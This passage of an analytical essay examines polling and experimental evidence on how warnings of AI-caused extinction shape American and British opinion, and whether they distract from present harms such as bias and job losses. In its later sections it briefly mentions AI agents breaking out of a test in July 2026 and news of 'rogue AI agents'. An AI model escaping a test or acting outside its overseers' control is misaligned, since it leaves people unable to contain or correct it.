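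or about 3.75 percentage points. Each fraction under the square root measures how much one poll's result would vary by chance, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% range. The real change could plausibly be anything from a fall of nearly one point to a rise of almost seven. (The 3-point margin that Reuters published applies to a single poll. A comparison of two polls contains the errors of both.)

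In Quinnipiac polls, 55% of respondents in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The big rise came before March, when the share was already 11 points higher than in April 2025, according to Birnbaum (2026) in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*.

The September warnings probably did little to change people's general opinion of AI, at least in the first few weeks. But neither question mentions extinction, so someone who already thought AI was harmful because it might take her job would give the same answer after she began to fear human extinction.

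YouGov has polled Americans about extinction using the same question each time. On 3 April 2023, days after the open letter calling for a pause, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race (YouGov, 2023). In YouGov's November 2023 poll of 1,989 adults, the figure was 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024. This ten-point fall is too large to be sampling error, and it happened while well-known researchers were still giving warnings. Repeated warnings evidently don't guarantee that concern will grow or even hold steady.

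### Who became more worried?

Concern has since risen again, but very unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

That article was online by 15 September 2026, a week after the Coxon thread, so YouGov may have finished its interviews before or after the thread. But the thread is unlikely to explain most of the change, because Pew Research Center had found a very similar one by June. In Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share of liberal Democrats who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026. Among conservative Republicans, it fell by 14 points.

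Those two shifts roughly cancelled each other out. Pew's figure for all adults was 52% in both 2023 and June 2026, and it never moved more than two points in between. The one large jump came earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. ChatGPT was less than three weeks old at the time of the 2022 survey and became widely known over the following months. The first famous warnings also came in 2023, so a yearly poll can't separate people's reactions to ChatGPT from their reactions to the warnings.

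Party politics seems a likelier explanation for the split than warnings of extinction, because a warning that reached everyone should have worried conservatives too, unless they distrusted the people giving it. The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share barely changed, so Democrats were turning against AI on issues unrelated to extinction. President Trump supports rapid AI development, and some Democrats now treat the industry as his ally. Senator Chris Van Hollen, quoted in Common Dreams, accused technology investors of backing Trump in return for "a free hand on AI policy".

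The size of the party gap depends on the question. ABC found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw extinction as a high risk. In Politico's poll, 72% of people who voted for Harris in 2024 and 61% of those who voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* calls that "little difference". CBS found that people's views didn't closely follow party or age.

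### What else was frightening people?

The public was hearing about AI's dangers from the news as well as from campaigners. People who had read about the July attack on Hugging Face didn't need Coxon to tell them that AI could get out of control. Quinnipiac said its September results came after "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that covers both the incidents and the people who warned about them.

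Jobs are probably a bigger cause of the general hostility. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year before. CBS found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. People who turn against AI because of their jobs may be more willing to believe other bad things about it, including that it will kill everyone. Data centres are another source of hostility, with 65% of Americans opposed to building one in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

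These worries were growing in the same months, along with paid campaigns on both sides of the debate, so polls can't measure how much each contributed. Experiments can at least isolate the effect of a warning, because researchers randomly assign who reads it.

### What does reading a warning do?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In three studies between February and June 2024, the researchers recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Of these, 1,500 lived in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group saw five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second saw five about present harms such as bias, and a third saw five about benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the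 style of the New York Times so that the quality of writing would be similar across groups.

People who saw the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest, but people saw only five headlines.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes readers' opinions. Four groups read neutral articles with or without such language. A fifth group, of 97 people, read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, including whether humans might lose control of AI and whether AI was good for society.

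The human terms made little or no difference, but the alarming articles had a substantial effect. Hou and colleagues had included those articles mainly to check that opinions could change at all in one sitting. Their readers were also unusually attentive. Unlike people scrolling through X, they were under pressure to read to the end, because each received $16.50 and the researchers excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

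A text can also raise fear without containing a warning. Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post to one another with little human involvement. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* reports an experiment, run shortly after Moltbook appeared, in which 170 Americans read a short article about either such networks or ordinary uses of AI. Those who read about the networks saw AI as more of an existential threat, and heavy users of AI accounted for most of the difference. An experiment with about 85 people in each group can reliably detect only fairly large effects (above roughly 0.4 standard deviations), and the finding about heavy users rests on even fewer people, so both results need replicating. But the experiment fits the suspicion that strange news about AI frightens people at least as much as campaigners' warnings do.

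### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares tested a longer argument when they surveyed their Harvard audience again at the end of the event. Soares had spoken for 13 minutes, Kestin had questioned him for 35, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience had asked questions for another 13. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) kept the same estimate, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs.

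Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The experts may have already taken the arguments into account, or they may have been better at spotting the weak ones, but ten people are too few to tell which.

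There was no control group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. The answer ranges also add some noise. They were 20 points wide in the middle of the scale, so someone who moved from 59% to 61% would count as having moved from 50% to 70%. About half of the roughly 180 people in the room aren't in the comparison.

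The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns on the subject, has run similar before-and-after tests with news articles and videos. Their main weakness, shared with the Harvard survey and the experiments, is that people answer within minutes of reading or listening. The effect may be gone by the next week, or it could grow if a first warning makes people notice later ones. Nobody has followed readers for long enough to find out.

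### Does fear of extinction make people act?

Campaigners usually want people to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages would be most likely to get them to do so. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and chose the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

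Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. A parent can more easily imagine losing a child to a chatbot's influence than a superintelligence causing human extinction. The explanation is plausible, but the message test didn't measure any of these causes.

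The method also only ranks the themes against each other. People had to choose the least compelling message in every set, so some theme had to come last, even if all six would move millions of people to act. The ranking shows that extinction is a weaker appeal than jobs, but it doesn't show that extinction is ineffective. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy slogan can lower a theme's rank. Mental health did badly largely because of a single line about AI as a therapist. The research was also done before the summer of 2026, when loss of control became much easier to imagine.

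Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, whose earlier survey also found that existential risk ranked last among people's worries about AI. Their result suggests that people who fear extinction could campaign on present harms because those harms are more persuasive, a tactic that AI ethics researchers may find ironic.

### The complaint from AI ethics

In 2023 the editors of Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Gebru has called the extinction story a diversion by some of the people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention to go to known problems, such as misinformation, biased training data and loss of privacy. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that "AI is already killing us today", through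 unemployment and surveillance among other things.

Some critics think focusing on extinction is unjust. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy groups in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Its examples include misinformation in Kenya, which was damaging politics before chatbots existed. On this view, the extinction debate takes up time and also determines whose lives people see as being at stake.

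AI safety researchers often reply that a danger to everyone deserves attention even if it is improbable. The philosopher Huw Price defended that position against Nature's editors in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the worse a potential catastrophe is, the lower the probability at which people should start to take it seriously. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses extinction as speculative, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction aren't a distraction, because a danger can deserve attention and still draw it away from other problems.

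*Humanity in the Age of AI*, from December 2025, makes the stronger claim that the preconditions for catastrophe, including AI systems that strategically work against people, had not appeared after sixty years of research. That claim would be harder to make after July 2026, when AI agents broke out of a test, although doing so is still far from taking over the world.

### Are people distracted?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether warnings of extinction distract individuals from AI's present harms. On the whole, people who read about extinction did not become less worried about bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first study, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did, by 0.18 points out of five.

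One result did suggest that warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference would be statistically significant on its own, but the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Testing that many at the usual threshold would produce three or four false positives by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After the researchers corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.051).

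The third study was larger and found a difference of 0.11 in the opposite direction. The plausible range, based on its figures, is about −0.2 to 0.4, so a drop as big as the earlier one is unlikely among Americans. Half the people in the second study were British, but the third had no British participants, so an effect only in Britain is still possible, though there's no obvious reason to expect one.

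Polls also find more concern about other risks than about extinction. Among the risks that ABC asked about in October 2026, 73% of respondents called hacking a high risk, 65% the loss of many jobs and 54% rising inequality, compared with 33% for extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, after a month of headlines about extinction, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Earlier, in March 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

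AI safety advocates have emphasized the experiments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". He also notes that Hoes had promoted her paper with the phrase "sci-fi doom", which suggests she did not want to help people who fear extinction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

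Her caution is right, because a rating scale can easily miss distraction. Participants could rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but distraction happens when people have to choose, for example between two petitions or two charities. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, and asked others whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI, but their main conclusion is based on the ratings.

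### Attention and money

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the distraction claim into two steps. The first is that talk of extinction has certain effects, and the second is that those effects draw attention away from present harms. The supposed effects it lists are hype, the prominence of executives, companies' focus on the future, and politicians writing laws for AI systems that don't exist yet.

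Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction. The paper's main objection to the first step is that ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. On the companies' focus, the paper points out that Google took its image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, so present harms can still embarrass a company into acting. That is only one case, and a company can fix an embarrassing product while lobbying against rules on discrimination.

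The paper disputes the second step, arguing that attention is not fixed. It cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady as talk of extinction increased, and that ethics organizations kept receiving funding. The paper concludes that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported".

That seems fair as a verdict on the evidence that critics have offered, but Grunewald's figures can't show that there was no distraction. Interest in all kinds of AI risk rose after ChatGPT. If searches about discrimination would have doubled without the extinction debate and instead grew by half, they would still have grown. To rule this out, someone would need to know what would have happened without the warnings, and a trend line doesn't contain that information. (Critics may want to know that one of the paper's seven authors works for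 the Future of Life Institute.)

Whether warnings of extinction draw money away from work on present harms may depend on who is paying. A billionaire who funds research on superintelligence because he fears extinction might otherwise have given the money to malaria nets or spent it on himself, in which case AI ethics has lost nothing. But when a government research agency has a fixed budget for "AI risk", a grant for one kind of work probably leaves less for another. Funding totals for the whole field would not show this difference.

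The paper also acknowledges that some choices are real trade-offs. Engineers who remove biased and abusive text from training data are reducing a present harm, but someone who expects a superintelligence to seize power might think this work does nothing to prevent that and want the engineers to work on something else.

### Why editors and legislators may be different

Even if readers can worry about two things at once, stories about extinction can take limited front-page space from other stories about AI. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI each week. If it replaces three stories about biased software with three about extinction, its readers will learn less about bias, even if they would all still call it a serious problem in a poll. If the warnings instead persuade the editor to run thirteen stories, coverage of bias stays the same. Hoes and Gilardi couldn't observe how editors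 respond to the warnings, because they chose the headlines themselves.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, accepts the experiments as evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction distract individuals from other concerns. It leaves open whether the warnings affect funding, regulators' attention and the choice of experts. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

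Warnings of extinction could distract legislators even if they don't distract voters. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public ranks an issue low, lobbyists and institutions have more influence over it than voters do. In their June 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. A few hundred politicians and their advisers may therefore decide what AI policy covers, and a national poll would include almost none of them. A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

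Government action only partly supports the critics' claim that warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns. The British government's 2023 summit concentrated on catastrophic risks, but President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* uses that veto as evidence that politicians weren't preoccupied with the distant future. That evidence is weaker now, because in 2025 he signed SB 53, a law on safety plans. Still, the deepfake laws came first, and SB 53 didn't repeal them. It isn't known which other bills the legislature might have passed with the time it spent on SB 53.

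In Washington, the warnings may even have drawn attention to other complaints about AI. On 15 September 2026, a week after the thread, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined a forum on AI that drew industry insiders, watchdogs and legislators. Common Dreams reports that Sanders complained in his speech that a handful of the world's richest people were making nearly all the decisions about AI. AI ethics researchers have made much the same complaint for years, usually to smaller audiences.
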